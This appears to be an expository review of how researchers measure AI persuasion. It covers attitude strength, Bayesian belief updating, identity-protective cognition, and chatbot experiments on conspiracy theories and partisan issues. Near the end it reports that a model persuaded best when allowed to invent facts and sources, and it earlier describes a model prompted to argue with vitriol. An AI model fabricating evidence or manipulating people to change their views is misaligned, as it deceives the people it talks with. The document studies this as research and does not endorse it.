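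The ELM also implies that extra thought makes an argument more persuasive only if the thoughts are favourable. An argument against a person's own view of immigration could easily prompt objections, which might cancel out the benefit of longer thought. This makes the theory hard to refute with strong arguments alone. The exam experiment was a sharper test because it included weak arguments, which the ELM predicts will persuade less when people think more. Argyle and colleagues did not instruct GPT-4 to argue badly, so their experiment lacked this comparison. They warn against reading too much into the result and note that elaboration may depend on more internal motivation than a randomized experiment can supply.

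Their topics also varied in how involving they were. More than a quarter of the participants in each experiment started out neutral. Liberals changed their views more on schools than on immigration, where earlier research found that they hold their views with more moral conviction. Value-relevant involvement would predict this difference, but GPT-4 may also have had better conservative arguments about schools than about immigration, and the researchers couldn't separate the two explanations.

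### Arguments or cues?

The ELM predicts that cues have most influence when the target claim matters little to participants. Chatbots provide many cues, since they write fluently, sound confident and give long answers full of figures. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) describes people who use the simple rule that longer messages are better, and cites an experiment in which such people agreed more with nine arguments than with three. Researchers have since found that AI persuades largely through dense factual claims, but participants may have weighed those facts or merely noticed how many there were.

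Good arguments can also make their source seem more expert. In the exam experiment, students rated how qualified the author was on an 11-point scale. Naming the Carnegie Commission as the author instead of a school class raised the rating from 5.7 to 6.8, but replacing weak arguments with strong ones raised it from 4.9 to 7.6. A chatbot that argues well will probably seem like an expert even if nobody introduces it as one.

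This could affect which model looks most dangerous. One model might sound authoritative but argue badly, like the expert with weak arguments, while another argues well but lacks authority, like the school class with strong arguments. Among students with nothing at stake, the expert with weak arguments was more persuasive (0.25 versus −0.12), although that difference could have been chance. Among those who might have to take the exam, the school class with strong arguments was more persuasive (0.61 versus −0.38). A developer who tested both models only on trivial claims could therefore rank them in the wrong order for claims that matter to people.

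Participants in an AI experiment may think harder about a trivial claim than they would at home. Krugman (1965), in *The Impact of Television Advertising*, complained that advertising researchers were taking persuasion scores from captive audiences, and suspected that the questionnaires created involvement. A person who has to rate street lamps, discuss them with a chatbot and rate them again has probably given them more thought than ever before. Krugman also believed that uninvolved people change gradually, through repetition, and that their stated attitude may not change until after they have bought the product. An experiment that measures attitudes only just before and after a single conversation would miss that kind of influence.

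Researchers could adapt the 1981 design to test whether participants are responding to the quality of the arguments. They might tell half of the participants that the dimmer lamps are coming to their own street next month and the other half that the lamps are coming to a distant city, then have the chatbot give either sound or poor arguments of the same length. If poor arguments persuaded participants as much as sound ones, the shift would have little to do with the quality of the arguments.

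A poor sleeper judging an invented sleep supplement, like those in the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, has a lot at stake and no knowledge of the product. Johnson found that argument quality mattered most under such conditions. A shift on a claim like this therefore probably gives a fair measure of how well a model's arguments persuade people who want the right answer. It is a much poorer guide to how well they persuade people whose values are at stake, since those people resisted even strong arguments in the studies that Johnson and Eagly reviewed.

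## Attitude strength and why entrenched views move less

People usually hold strong attitudes about an issue when their values are at stake, but a strong attitude can also come from knowing a subject well or having argued about it for years. The usual definition of attitude strength comes from a book that Richard Petty and Jon Krosnick edited in 1995. Howe and Krosnick, in *The Psychology of Public Opinion*, divide attitude strength into resistance to change, stability over time, influence on thought and influence on behaviour.

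A persuasion experiment directly measures only an attitude's resistance to change. An attitude can be stable over time without being resistant, as McGuire's work on toothbrushing suggests, so an opinion that has lasted for decades won't necessarily be hard for a chatbot to change. When an entrenched view does move less, it may do so for several reasons, and whether results on weakly held claims carry over to it depends on which reasons apply.

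### What goes with strength

Tormala and Rucker review seven features of an attitude that help to predict its strength:

- Certainty is confidence in the attitude. A person can be clear about what they think without believing that everyone else should agree.
- Importance is how much the person cares about it. People tend to care more when an issue touches their interests, values or social identity.
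- Knowledge can mean how much a person knows about the subject, or how much they feel they know.
- Accessibility is how quickly the attitude comes to mind.
- Extremity is its distance from neutral.
- Moral conviction is the sense that the attitude reflects what is objectively right or wrong.
- Ambivalence is having both favourable and unfavourable reactions, or feeling torn. Unlike the others, it usually weakens an attitude.

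Two people can give the same rating but differ on most of these. Luttrell and Togans (2021) describe two people who are against eating meat, one because they think meat production is immoral and the other because they don't like the taste. A chatbot that suggests a good recipe might persuade the second person but probably not the first. People who see a moral basis for their attitude are also less willing to compromise and more hostile to those who disagree.

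Some of these features can change within a single session. In one experiment that Tormala and Rucker describe, researchers gave people false feedback that their attitudes rested on either morality or tradition. Attitudes predicted intentions better in the morality group. In another, people who had written down their attitudes to some puzzles three times could later report them faster than people who had written them down once. Howe and Krosnick cite experiments in which people were less likely to report having no opinion on a topic when an interviewer asked about it a second time. This suggests that the first rating in a before-and-after design could slightly strengthen a weak attitude just before the chatbot tries to change it.

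### How far these features go together

The features of attitude strength tend to be modestly correlated, but extremity and knowledge are almost uncorrelated. People can become more extreme by thinking about an issue or discussing it with others who agree, without learning anything new.

One feature of attitude strength can also change the effect of another. In a 2008 experiment by Clarkson and colleagues, described by Tormala and Rucker, people read about a new department store. The researchers separately varied how mixed the information was and how certain people felt about their attitude, then showed them a message that challenged it. Certainty increased resistance to the message among people with one-sided impressions but reduced it among people with mixed impressions. A researcher who sorted participants by certainty alone could therefore put some of the most persuadable people in the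 "strong" group.

Few researchers have compared many features of attitudes in the same people, according to Conner, Wilding and Norman (2022) in *Testing predictors of attitude strength as determinants of attitude stability*. To do so, they surveyed 477 British adults three times, a month apart, about Covid precautions such as wearing a face covering. Of eight possible predictors, importance best predicted both whether an attitude stayed the same and whether people acted on it. When the researchers tested all eight together, certainty, felt knowledge and moral basis also helped to predict stability. In the same test for behaviour, only importance and a close match between thoughts and feelings were still predictive, and only importance was after the researchers controlled for stability.

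This fits a 2017 review in which Howe and Krosnick listed 11 features related to attitude strength and identified importance as a key one. But Conner and colleagues didn't try to change anyone's mind, so their results can't show which feature best predicts resistance to persuasion. They also measured several features with a single question each, and their topic was unusual because nearly half of the answers about behaviour reported full compliance.

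Most studies of resistance itself examine one feature of an attitude at a time. In 1996, John Bassili asked people about employment quotas, pornography laws and hate speech, then raised counterpoints to their answers. People with more extreme views changed them less. Other researchers have found more resistance among people whose attitudes are more important to them, more certain, more accessible or more moralized. If researchers ask only one question about attitude strength, it should probably be about importance, given its record of predicting stability and behaviour. Those who also ask about certainty should ask about ambivalence too.

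Whether strong attitudes are harder to change depends on the kind of message. In a 2019 experiment on recycling, also covered in Tormala and Rucker's review, people who held their attitude for moral reasons were more open to a moral argument against it than to a practical one, and the reverse was true of people with practical reasons. *Attitude Strength* (2023), a review of developments since the 1995 book, likewise reports that some persuasion techniques might work better on strong attitudes than on weak ones. Unlike a fixed message, a model could adapt its argument to a particular person's reasons for holding a view.

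### Sherif's range of acceptable positions

In Muzafer Sherif's social judgment theory, an attitude is a range of positions. To measure the range, a researcher shows a person, say, nine statements that run from one extreme of an issue to the other, and asks which are acceptable and which are objectionable. The acceptable statements make up the latitude of acceptance, the objectionable ones the latitude of rejection, and any unmarked ones the latitude of noncommitment. People who are "ego-involved", meaning the issue is part of how they see themselves, reject many statements and leave few or none unmarked.

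Carolyn Sherif, who helped develop social judgment theory, tested it with her students. In *Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action*, Sherif, Kelly and colleagues report that members of a left-wing student group rejected an average of 5.7 out of nine positions on the bombing of North Vietnam, while students in general rejected 2.8. On average, the activists rejected every statement on the other side, the undecided statement, and the mildest statement on their own side. A chatbot arguing for a moderate compromise would have been defending a position they had already rejected.

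People can have high ego involvement in an issue without holding an extreme position on it. During a 1966 Senate race in Texas, many Democrats were undecided or only mildly in favour of a candidate, and would have given ratings near the middle of a scale. The politically active ones among them still rejected about as many positions as people with extreme views did, while the inactive ones were mostly noncommittal.

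Sherif and colleagues report a study that closely resembles a modern comparison of weak and entrenched claims. Pretests had identified two topics that students cared about, choosing an occupation with an adequate income and learning to get along with others. The researchers added two that students were unlikely to care about, the merits of the German general Paul von Hindenburg and the prospects of an unknown comedian called O'Keefe. The 255 students marked their positions, and about two weeks later half of them read a short message against their view on each topic. The others read about unrelated subjects, such as flu vaccine. The table shows the percentage of each group whose preferred position then moved towards the side opposing their original view.

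| Topic | Opposing message | Unrelated message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation and income | 49.5 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Getting along with others | 58.5 | 36.3 | 22.2 |
| O'Keefe | 78.1 | 28.5 | 49.6 |
| Hindenburg | 80.1 | 35.6 | 44.5 |

The opposing messages moved about twice as many people on the topics they didn't care about as on the topics they did, once the changes that followed unrelated messages are subtracted. But students presumably also knew much less about Hindenburg than about getting along with people, and Sherif and colleagues accepted that the change on such topics might reflect a lack of information. They suggested that "learning" might be a better word for it than attitude change, and said the same of much other research with unfamiliar or trivial topics.

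### Four explanations for a smaller shift

Prior information may be enough to explain why entrenched views move less, even when people aren't stubborn and don't dislike an argument's conclusion. Someone who has read fifty articles on abortion has less to learn from the next one than someone reading their first article on street lamps.

Active resistance means working to keep one's view, for instance by looking for faults in the message or doubting its source. *Attitude Change* (Wood, 2000) describes an experiment in which Lundgren and Prislin induced this behaviour. People motivated to be accurate chose to read arguments on both sides and ended up with fairly neutral attitudes. People motivated to defend their own position chose arguments that supported it, thought of more support for it, and reported more polarized attitudes. Outside the laboratory, loyalty to a political or religious group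 is one source of this motive to defend a position.

Entrenched views may also move less because there is little room left on the scale, as with the Democrats who already rated the gun law at 90. This explanation applies only when a message pushes people further in the direction they already lean, not when it argues against them, as GPT-4 did in the experiments by Argyle and colleagues. A coarse scale can hide movement in either direction, since a firm opponent may soften a little and still choose 1 out of 7.

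Finally, people may have heard the arguments before. The political scientists James Druckman and Thomas Leeper examined this problem, known as pretreatment, in a 2012 article. If an argument about abortion changed someone's mind ten years ago and the change lasted, a chatbot that repeats the argument today will probably have no further effect. A control group doesn't solve the problem, because its members have heard the argument too.

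Pretreatment is easy to confuse with prior information, but it changes how a small shift in an experiment should be interpreted. A well-informed person gives less weight to any new argument, so the small shift is a fair measure of how much the argument would influence them. With pretreatment, the argument had already influenced the person before the study began, so the small shift underestimates its effect, and someone hearing it for the first time might move a lot.

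### A model of belief updating

A simple model from Bayesian statistics shows how much prior information could explain by itself. Suppose people have to estimate what percentage of a town's residents would sleep better with dimmer street lamps. Each person starts with a prior, which consists of a best estimate and a standard deviation that expresses how unsure they are. A person with a standard deviation of 8 thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that the true figure lies within 8 points of their estimate. A message has a position too, and a standard deviation that reflects how far off the person thinks it might be. If the uncertainty in both cases follows a bell-shaped normal curve, and the errors in the two are unrelated, the person should update as follows:

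shift = (message precision / (prior precision + message precision)) × (message position − prior position)

Precision is 1 divided by the squared standard deviation. The fraction is the weight the person gives to the message, and it falls as their prior becomes more precise.

In a hypothetical example, two people both start with an estimate of 50, but one is unsure, with a prior standard deviation of 20, and the other is fairly confident, with one of 8. Both hear a message giving the figure as 80, and both assign it a standard deviation of 25, which is a precision of 1/625, or 0.0016.

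| | Prior precision | Weight on message | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (standard deviation 20) | 1/400 = 0.0025 | 0.0016/0.0041 = 0.39 | 0.39 × 30 = 11.7 |
| Confident (standard deviation 8) | 1/64 = 0.0156 | 0.0016/0.0172 = 0.093 | 0.093 × 30 = 2.8 |

The unsure person moves about four times as far, although both trust the message equally and neither wants to reject it. A gap of this size between weakly held and entrenched claims is therefore not by itself evidence of motivated resistance. The confident person could have started out just as unsure and then heard roughly eight messages of similar quality.

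Active resistance could produce the same numbers. If the unsure person distrusted the message so much that they gave it a standard deviation of 62.5 instead of 25, they would also move by only 2.8 points. An experimenter can't tell from the ratings alone whether a participant was confident in their own view or distrusted the message.

The model can also represent pretreatment. After hearing the message, the unsure person is at 61.7 with a standard deviation of about 15.6. If they hear the same evidence again in an experiment a month later, they should not move, because none of it is new. A different message with the same position and reliability, but based on independent evidence, should move them by another 5.1 points.

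This model suits estimates of a quantity better than attitudes. A person's support for abortion rights isn't a guess at some true number, and it may depend on values that no evidence bears on. The model also ignores the ends of the scale. According to the formula, doubling the distance between the message and the prior doubles the shift if the person finds the message equally reliable, but under Sherif's social judgment theory, a message deep in someone's latitude of rejection should have little effect. A supporter of the model could reply that people reasonably suspect a source is unreliable when its position seems absurd to them, but this reply makes the model harder to refute.

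### Telling the explanations apart

Lack of room on the scale is the easiest explanation to test. Researchers can compare people who gave the same first rating but differ in how much they care, or have the chatbot argue in a direction that leaves plenty of room to move. In the study with Hindenburg and O'Keefe, the students started with moderate positions on all four topics, so lack of room can't explain why they moved less on the ones they cared about.

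Researchers can test the effect of prior information by supplying it themselves. They could give some participants one page about an invented town's street lighting and others ten pages with the same balance of evidence, then have everyone talk to the same chatbot. If the second group changed their views less, the cause would probably be the extra information, because participants would have no existing loyalty to an invented town. Researchers could also roughly estimate the prior standard deviation by asking participants for the lowest and highest figures they consider plausible, then check the size of the shift against the formula.

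Active resistance should depend on the direction of the message. In the model, the confident person at 50 moves 2.8 points towards either a message at 80 or an equally reliable one at 20. Someone defending a view would instead accept the message that supports it and dismiss the one that opposes it. That difference wouldn't be conclusive evidence of active resistance, since people may believe from past experience that the sources on one side are less reliable. A better test would change people's motives while keeping the information the same, as Lundgren and Prislin did, and see whether people move by a different amount.

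People's certainty after a message can also show whether they resisted it. Tormala and Rucker describe a 2002 experiment in which people argued against a message that challenged their attitude. Everyone read the same arguments, but the researchers led some people to believe the arguments were strong and others to believe they were weak. Neither group changed its attitude, but those who thought they had resisted strong arguments became more certain that they had been right. Under the updating model, a message from a different position can't make people more certain without also moving them at least a little towards it. Greater certainty with no movement therefore points to active resistance. An AI persuasion experiment that measured only agreement would record no effect, even though the message had entrenched the view further.

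Researchers could test for pretreatment by having a chatbot ask each participant which arguments they already know, then randomly assigning it to use either those or new ones. People who had heard none of the arguments would first need to rate their quality, since an argument may be familiar because it is good. If the new arguments persuaded people much better than equally good familiar ones, pretreatment would be a likely explanation.

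But familiar arguments can also fail because people have practised answering them. McGuire and Papageorgis (1961) found that people who had read and refuted arguments against a belief resisted an attack on it two days later better than people who had only listed reasons in its favour. McGuire called this inoculation. Unlike inoculated people, pretreated people have already moved towards the other side, so researchers can only tell the two apart with a rating from before they first heard the arguments. To get one, researchers would have to randomly expose some participants to the arguments weeks before the main experiment and measure their views before and after that first exposure.

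## Identity-protective cognition and AI persuasion

People can resist an argument they understand and can't fault out of loyalty to a group. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues use the term "identity-protective cognition" for judging evidence in the way that keeps one in good standing with one's group. If this tendency is as powerful as they believe, a chatbot might persuade most people about street lamps but hardly anyone about gun control, and better arguments would make little difference.

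### Why people might side with their group

Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, give the argument in full. It runs roughly like this:

1. People depend on groups that share their moral outlook, for friendship, trust and sometimes work.
2. Opposing answers to a factual question, such as whether human activity is warming the climate, can become badges of membership in rival groups.
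3. One person's answer has almost no effect on the world. A voter who is wrong about climate change doesn't make the planet any warmer.
4. Disagreeing with the group, on the other hand, can cost that person the trust of friends, or even a livelihood.
5. People therefore tend to read evidence in favour of their group's position, whether or not they realize it.
6. Good reasoners do this more effectively, because they can find support for the group's position that others would miss.

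Kahan and colleagues consider identity-protective cognition rational for each individual but bad for society, which stays divided over facts that everyone needs to get right. They contrast their account with the view that people disagree about such facts because they understand science poorly. If that view were right, people who reason well should disagree less, but Kahan and colleagues expect them to disagree more.

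The second step rarely applies. Americans don't split into opposing groups over whether antibiotics work or whether phone radiation is dangerous. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook chose scientific issues that seemed likely to divide people by ideology, but found very little partisan disagreement on most of them. Researchers therefore can't assume that a controversial claim is linked to group identity. A claim with no such link today may also acquire one later.

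Party membership is also only a rough guide to the groups that matter. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, doubts that many ordinary people define themselves by ideology, but accepts political outlook as a decent proxy for the ties that do define them. It prefers to measure people's values on two scales:

- **Hierarchy–egalitarianism** concerns whether authority and resources should follow rank and social role, or be spread equally.
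- **Individualism–communitarianism** concerns whether people should fend for themselves, or society should look after everyone's welfare and may limit individual choices to do so.

"Cultural cognition" is the project's name for identity-protective cognition among groups defined by these values. On guns and on most environmental and technological risks, hierarchical individualists tend to disagree with egalitarian communitarians. Many public-health disputes divide people along other lines. Hierarchical individualists are more often Republican, but Kahan and colleagues note that people with strong values of this kind aren't especially partisan. An AI experiment that records only party membership could fail to identify these people.

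### The gun-control table

To test the theory, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each person then read the results of a made-up study and had to say what they showed. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* illustrates the task with these figures:

| | Crime went up | Crime went down |
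|---|---|---|
| Cities that banned concealed handguns | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime fell in 75 of the 298 cities with a ban (25 percent) and in 21 of the 128 without one (16 percent), so the table supports the ban. Most people instead notice the 223 cities with a ban where crime rose, and conclude that bans go with more crime. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that the correct answer counted against the ban. The remaining participants saw the numbers presented as a trial of a skin cream, again in two versions with opposite correct answers.

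Overall, 59 percent of participants gave the wrong answer. On the skin cream problem, more numerate people did better, and politics made no meaningful difference. On the gun ban problem, people did better when the correct answer suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated this advantage at 25 percentage points for people who scored three out of nine on the numeracy test, and at 45 points for people who scored seven. They concluded that numerate people do the harder calculation only when the tempting answer doesn't suit their politics.

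The difference between 25 and 45 points has a wide margin of error of 16 points either way, and only about one participant in ten scored seven or more. Kahan and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that a person of average politics and numeracy was about 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed that crime rose. They suggested that many people on both sides already expected gun bans to fail. If so, participants' expectations affected how well they read the table even where their politics did not, which weakens the case that loyalty explains the other results.

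Most attempts to replicate the result have not found the effect of numeracy. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one successful replication, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, gave 746 Western Europeans data on immigration and used both cultural scales. They reported reproducing the motivated numeracy effect, but not the greater polarization among highly numerate people that the last step of the theory predicts. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, numeracy did not affect how much people's attitudes biased their reading of the evidence.

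Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project questioned in 2017 whether an early failed replication was convincing, and members of the original team argued that small convenience samples might hide the effect. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore tested five divisive issues on a nationally representative panel of 2,355 Americans, which one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable. People were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy improved their accuracy by the same amount whether or not it did. On gun control, the pattern leaned the other way, with an answer that suited people's politics giving an advantage of 19 points among the less numerate and 2 points among the more numerate.

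The sixth step of the theory is therefore probably wrong as a general claim, which gives AI researchers one less reason to expect well-educated participants to be the hardest to persuade with evidence. The fifth step has better support, since people in the larger study still interpreted the numbers in their own side's favour.

### Loyalty or prior belief?

Even that finding doesn't establish that loyalty is the cause. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) object that the usual experiments change more than people's motives. When researchers swap a study's result so that it contradicts a Democrat's politics, it usually also contradicts the Democrat's prior beliefs about the facts. When they instead attach a party's name to a proposal, they also give people information about its likely contents. *Rethinking the Link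 Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021), by the same three researchers, argues that group identity is often confounded with prior factual beliefs.

A calculation shows why this matters. Suppose half of all studies of gun bans are sound and always reach the right answer, while the other half are worthless and come out either way at random. A reader who is 90 percent sure that bans reduce crime learns that a new study found the opposite. If the study is sound, it could say this only if the reader is wrong, which the reader thinks has a probability of 0.1. If it is worthless, the probability is 0.5. The reader should then put the chance that the study is sound at

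(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.17

If the study had agreed with the reader, the figure would have been

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64

So the reader trusts a congenial study almost four times as much as an unwelcome one, even if they don't care what anyone else thinks. But the unwelcome study should still reduce their confidence in bans from 90 percent to 75 percent. A participant who calls a chatbot's evidence dubious may still be changing their mind, so complaints about the evidence are a poor measure of resistance.

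Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by asking people for their position on the issue before showing them the table. When the analysis included prior belief, a politically congenial answer still gave people an advantage of 8.1 points, and an answer that matched their prior belief added another 6.1. This suggests that both matter, but it isn't conclusive because a single question about someone's position captures only a small part of what they believe about an issue.

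### Do opposing arguments backfire?

If people defend their group's position, an argument against it might make them hold it more firmly. Researchers call this a backfire effect, or attitude polarization when it concerns attitudes rather than factual beliefs. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a backfire effect among some conservatives who received a correction of the false claim that weapons of mass destruction had been found in Iraq.

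Most later researchers have not found a backfire effect. Velez and Liu (2024) review this work in *Confronting Core Issues*. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested 52 issues on more than 10,000 people without seeing a backfire. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock looked for one on gun control days after a mass shooting in Orlando and didn't find one either. In 2023 Coppock reported that, across a wide range of survey experiments, people moved in the direction of the evidence by about the same amount whatever their initial views. Democrats and Republicans who read the same argument would then both move towards it, and the distance between them would stay about the same.

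Coppock's experiments left out group cues (signals of where a party or its leaders stand), so a defender of Kahan's theory could say the experiments didn't threaten anyone's identity. Tappin, Adam Berinsky and Rand included such cues and found that messages were still about as persuasive when people learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position.

Perhaps the issues didn't matter enough to the participants. As Velez recounts in New Instruments' *The Fairest Test*, he and Liu therefore asked each person which issue was most important to them, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 write arguments about it. In five experiments, calm counterarguments never made people's views more extreme, and sometimes made people less certain or weakened their attitudes. When the researchers had the model attack people's positions with vitriol, attitudes became more extreme.

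Since the calm arguments concerned issues people cherished equally, people probably reacted to the hostility. Chatbots are polite unless someone instructs them otherwise, so most AI persuasion experiments are unlikely to produce a backfire, even on identity-linked claims. Their results don't rule out a backfire from an abusive political bot.

### AI against committed believers

Kahan's theory predicts that AI persuasion will produce small shifts on identity-linked claims, whatever arguments the model uses. A large shift would count against the theory even if the person kept it private, because Kahan and colleagues describe the social pressure as acting on what people believe, not only on what they say. The social penalties in the theory do arise when other people find out, and conversations with chatbots are usually private. Someone could therefore give up a belief and still say the expected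 things to friends.

Many psychologists think people hold conspiracy theories to satisfy emotional or social needs, which makes these beliefs a good place to look for identity-protective cognition. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it for three rounds, which took about eight minutes, while a control group discussed something unrelated with the model. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and 12.3 in another. They recontacted participants from the first experiment after ten days and after two months, and found no significant return to the old belief.

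The shift was 10.6 points for conspiracy theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election and 11.8 for those about the Covid pandemic. Both subjects divided Americans by party, so identity-protective cognition has difficulty explaining these results. The Covid result concerns belief in a plot and doesn't show that anyone became more willing to be vaccinated. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, extended the finding to theories with centuries-old religious and ethnic ties.

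People who called their conspiracy theory extremely important to their worldview shifted by only 5.8 points, less than half the average in either experiment, with a margin of error running from almost nothing to about 11 points. Research on attitude strength would predict this smaller shift. The result is weaker evidence about identity, because a theory can be central to how someone sees the world even if nobody they know believes it.

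Identity-protective cognition also implies that facts should do little to change beliefs. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 people, removing possible causes of an AI model's effect on conspiracy beliefs one at a time. The model still reduced belief when they told people that it would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. The effect shrank substantially only when they instructed the model to persuade without facts or evidence. The content of the argument therefore seems to matter a great deal for conspiracy believers.

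### AI and partisans

Conspiracy theories are often plainly false, so a model can cite strong evidence against them. Political disputes depend more on values. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) tested whether GPT-4o could move Americans towards moderate positions on two such disputes.

The first experiment, with 811 people, was about US support for Ukraine. Participants chose a position from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win), and Walter excluded those who chose 4 (keep support as it was). The model tried to persuade the rest to choose 4, and they ended up an average of 0.39 points closer to 4 than a control group did. Liberals and conservatives moved about equally. Most people on both sides didn't move at all, and those who did usually moved by one point.

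The control group talked about Ukraine with a chatbot that Walter had instructed to make them feel validated and more confident in their views. This could have exaggerated the effect by moving liberals and conservatives in that group further apart. But the gap between them hardly changed, from 1.80 to 1.84 points, so any exaggeration was probably small. Among participants who talked with the persuasive chatbot, the gap narrowed from 1.86 to 1.58. About a month later, Walter surveyed 70 percent of the participants again, in a study disguised to look unrelated, and the effect was still there.

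In the second experiment, on whether to admit fewer immigrants, the model, a written text and human persuaders all presented the same arguments. Walter had recruited the human persuaders from the other side of the issue. People moved towards the middle by 0.14 points after talking to the model, 0.24 after reading the text and 0.10 after talking to a human, though the last shift could have been chance. No method was reliably better than another. Even these small figures may be too high, because there was no control group without persuasion and people who start at the end of a scale can only move inwards.

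These shifts are small, as were those that Argyle and colleagues found on immigration and schools. Identity could be the reason, or it could be that evidence can't settle how many immigrants a country should admit, in which case a person with no group loyalties might not change their view much either. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need a claim that evidence can settle and that still signals group membership. The claims about election fraud come closest, and the shift on those was larger.

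In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), 266 people each considered one of 50 controversial topics, either by reading a statement or by debating with a chatbot. Their opinions barely changed, while the chatbot shifted considerably towards the position of the person it was talking to. The stability of people's opinions seems much more consistent with the theory, but some topics had little to do with group identity, such as whether schools should encourage parents to fit children with GPS trackers. With about five people per topic, the researchers could not compare identity-linked topics with the others. People's opinions may also have held steady because the chatbot kept giving ground, which made it a poor persuader, rather than because people resisted persuasion.

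In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), Americans defended their own view on issues such as postal voting or oil drilling, either against a chatbot or in an essay written alone. Those who argued with the chatbot moved 0.43 standard deviations further towards the other side than those who wrote essays. However, only 58 of the 527 participants wrote essays of any kind. Writing in favour of one's own view may also strengthen it, which would make the chatbot look more persuasive than it was.

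### Does it help that the opponent is a machine?

A chatbot doesn't belong to a rival group in the way a political opponent does, so people may feel freer to concede a point to it. Zhu and colleagues cite several studies in which people were more receptive to opposing messages from an AI source. But Costello and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work in which people were less receptive to corrections, advice and persuasion that carried an AI label.

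Experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that AI doesn't need to be identified as AI to persuade people. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the model reduced belief even when participants thought they were talking to a human. This counts against the idea that AI succeeds mainly because people don't see it as a member of the other side. The result doesn't show whether the same is true for partisan issues, since a stranger who disputes a conspiracy theory isn't necessarily a political enemy. A better test would have the same model introduce itself as a fellow party member, a supporter of the other party, or a machine.

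### Who resists

So far, measures of identity have been poor predictors of who moves least in response to AI persuasion, although they should predict this if identity protects people from it. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, none of political orientation, political extremism and religiosity consistently predicted the size of the shift. People who trusted generative AI and public institutions shifted more. Walter found no difference between liberals and conservatives, and political identity also didn't predict the outcome in a study of people who were unsure about conspiracy theories.

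But these tests are imprecise. Kahan's theory implies that people resist arguments against the particular claims their own group treats as badges of membership, not that conservatives resist more than liberals or religious people more than others. A devout Catholic has no religious reason to defend a theory about the moon landing, so religiosity should make no difference there even if Kahan's theory is right. Distrust of institutions could also partly reflect group identity, in which case the trust result would conceal some of identity's effect.

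It would be more informative to ask about the people around the participant. Costello and colleagues (2026) asked whether friends or family had ever said that they agreed with the conspiracy theory, but identity-protective cognition depends on what would happen to someone who stopped agreeing. Researchers could vary that directly. Everyone would talk to the same model about the same identity-linked claim, but a random half would be told beforehand that other members of their group would see their final answer. The evidence and prior beliefs would be the same in both halves, which would meet the objection of Tappin and colleagues. If people changed their answers much less when their group would see them, the expected social consequences would be the likely reason. Researchers would still need a later, private rating to find out whether those people had kept their belief or only hidden the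 change.

None of these AI experiments targeted a belief that defines a religious community, or a moral commitment that a person would be ashamed to abandon. Participants could reconsider a conspiracy theory, a level of military aid or an immigration policy and still remain Republicans, Democrats or Catholics. A model might change a Baptist's mind about the 2020 election without affecting whether they stay a Baptist. Researchers would have good ethical reasons not to try to change someone's religion, so the claims on which identity should matter most are also among the hardest to test.

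## Obscure and emerging real issues as targets

Researchers can avoid religious and moral commitments by choosing real issues that most people have hardly thought about. Some are new, such as rules for AI companions, while others are obscure, such as a wildlife law from 1900. Other researchers use puzzles and trivia questions, which have right answers that many participants don't know. Unlike an invented supplement, these subjects exist outside the experiment, so participants may come across them again.

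### Anthropic's emerging issues

Anthropic's 2024 study is a clear example of choosing claims by topic, though it is mainly of historical interest now because the newest model it tested was Claude 3 Opus. The researchers picked 28 topics, including online content moderation and ethical guidelines for space exploration, and wrote a supporting and an opposing claim for each, for a total of 56. One claim was that emotional AI companions should be regulated.

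The study had 3,832 participants. Three people wrote an argument for each claim, with a bonus for the most persuasive writer, and each model wrote arguments for the same claims under four sets of instructions. Three people then read each argument.

The researchers assumed that views on such topics are easier to change, but they couldn't test this because they included no polarized topics for comparison. The only other claims were undisputed facts in the control condition. People didn't change their minds about the freezing point of water, but that doesn't show whether they would also have kept their views on abortion.

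The seven-point scale also makes the averages harder to interpret. Most participants raised their rating by one point or not at all, so an average shift mostly reflects how many people moved up one point. One point is equivalent to about 17 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and a person whose view changed by half a point had to report either no change or twice the real one.

The design is better suited to ranking models, because every model argued for the same claims. Newer models were more persuasive than older ones of the same class, and Claude 3 Opus did about as well as the human writers. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes a comparison of 24 models in which mid-sized models matched human writers and the largest did not reliably beat them. A ranking from one set of topics and arguments may therefore not hold for another.

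The most persuasive instructions in Anthropic's study allowed the model to make up facts and sources. Their success may depend partly on the choice of topics, since few readers know enough about the regulation of AI companions to notice a false statistic. People would probably be more suspicious of a made-up figure on a subject they have argued about for years.

### Four obscure policies
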